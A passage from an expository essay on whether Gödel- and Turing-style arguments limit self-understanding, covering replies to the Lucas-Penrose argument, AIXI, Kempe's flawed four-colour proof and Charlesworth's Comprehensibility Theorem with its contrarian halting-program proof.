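4. The person can therefore establish something that F can't, so F doesn't capture the person's understanding. The same is true of any other program.

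If this argument were sound, people would be missing from AIXI's hypothesis class too, and AIXI would have no guarantee of learning to predict them.

The standard reply is that the third step assumes the person knows that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can typically prove that conditional too. A program that captured someone's whole mathematical ability might be so long that they couldn't recognise it as a description of themselves, let alone check it for contradictions.

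People can't take their own consistency for granted either. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and it won enough acceptance to help him become a Fellow of the Royal Society. In 1890, Percy Heawood found a flaw in it.

### What an agent can't prove about itself

In his 2014 paper in *Minds and Machines*, the computer scientist Charlesworth criticises attempts to use Gödel's and Turing's results to draw conclusions about how well agents can understand software. Following a 1998 paper by LaForte, Hayes and Ford, he objects that these arguments assume the agents are infallible and rely on vague ideas such as the method mathematicians use to decide problems correctly.

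He shows how such vagueness leads to paradox, using the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true." If the sentence were false, some human could correctly prove it, which would make it true. So it must be true. But a human has just proved it, so it must be false.

Charlesworth's own Comprehensibility Theorem avoids these problems by using formal proofs and allowing agents to make mistakes. It concerns an agent A and a program S that tries to tell whether other programs stop. A can be any function from whole numbers to whole numbers, so it may be incomputable and wrong about many things, and S may be wrong almost every time. In outline, the theorem states:

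If A can correctly deduce correctness-related properties of S, then A can correctly deduce that S doesn't have A's capability for solving halting problems.

These properties are demanding. For every program P, A must be able to prove whether S makes a wrong decision about P. If S gives an answer and A's formal system contains a proof of what that answer is, A must be able to prove it. A must also be able to prove that S's answers are always attempts to solve the halting problem, and to draw a few simple conclusions from all this.

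The proof uses a contrarian, S′, which asks S whether S′ will stop and does the opposite of what S answers:

| What S answers about S′ | What S′ does |
|---|---|
| It stops | Runs forever |
| It runs forever | Stops |
| Nothing | Runs forever |

S never gives the right answer about S′. But A can correctly deduce the required facts about S, so it can work out and prove what S′ does.

Suppose S always gives the same answers as A. A would then be right about S′ and S would be wrong, which is impossible if their answers are the same. So no agent can deduce all these properties of a program whose answers always match its own.

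Charlesworth turns this into a claim about self-understanding by adding an assumption he calls Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Under this assumption, an agent fully understands a physical phenomenon only if it can make deductions about a program that accurately simulates that phenomenon. If no program can simulate the agent, it can't meet this requirement for itself. If some program can, the theorem applies. Either way, the agent can't fully understand itself in this sense, whether it is a person or a machine.

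This comes close to the proof that the anonymous AIXI specialist lacked, but it depends on Knuth's Thesis, on which Charlesworth takes no position. He also says the result limits only *deductive* self-understanding. The standard is high because the agent must judge the program's answers about every possible program. Two FairBots can't meet that standard for each other, but they can still prove they will both cooperate.
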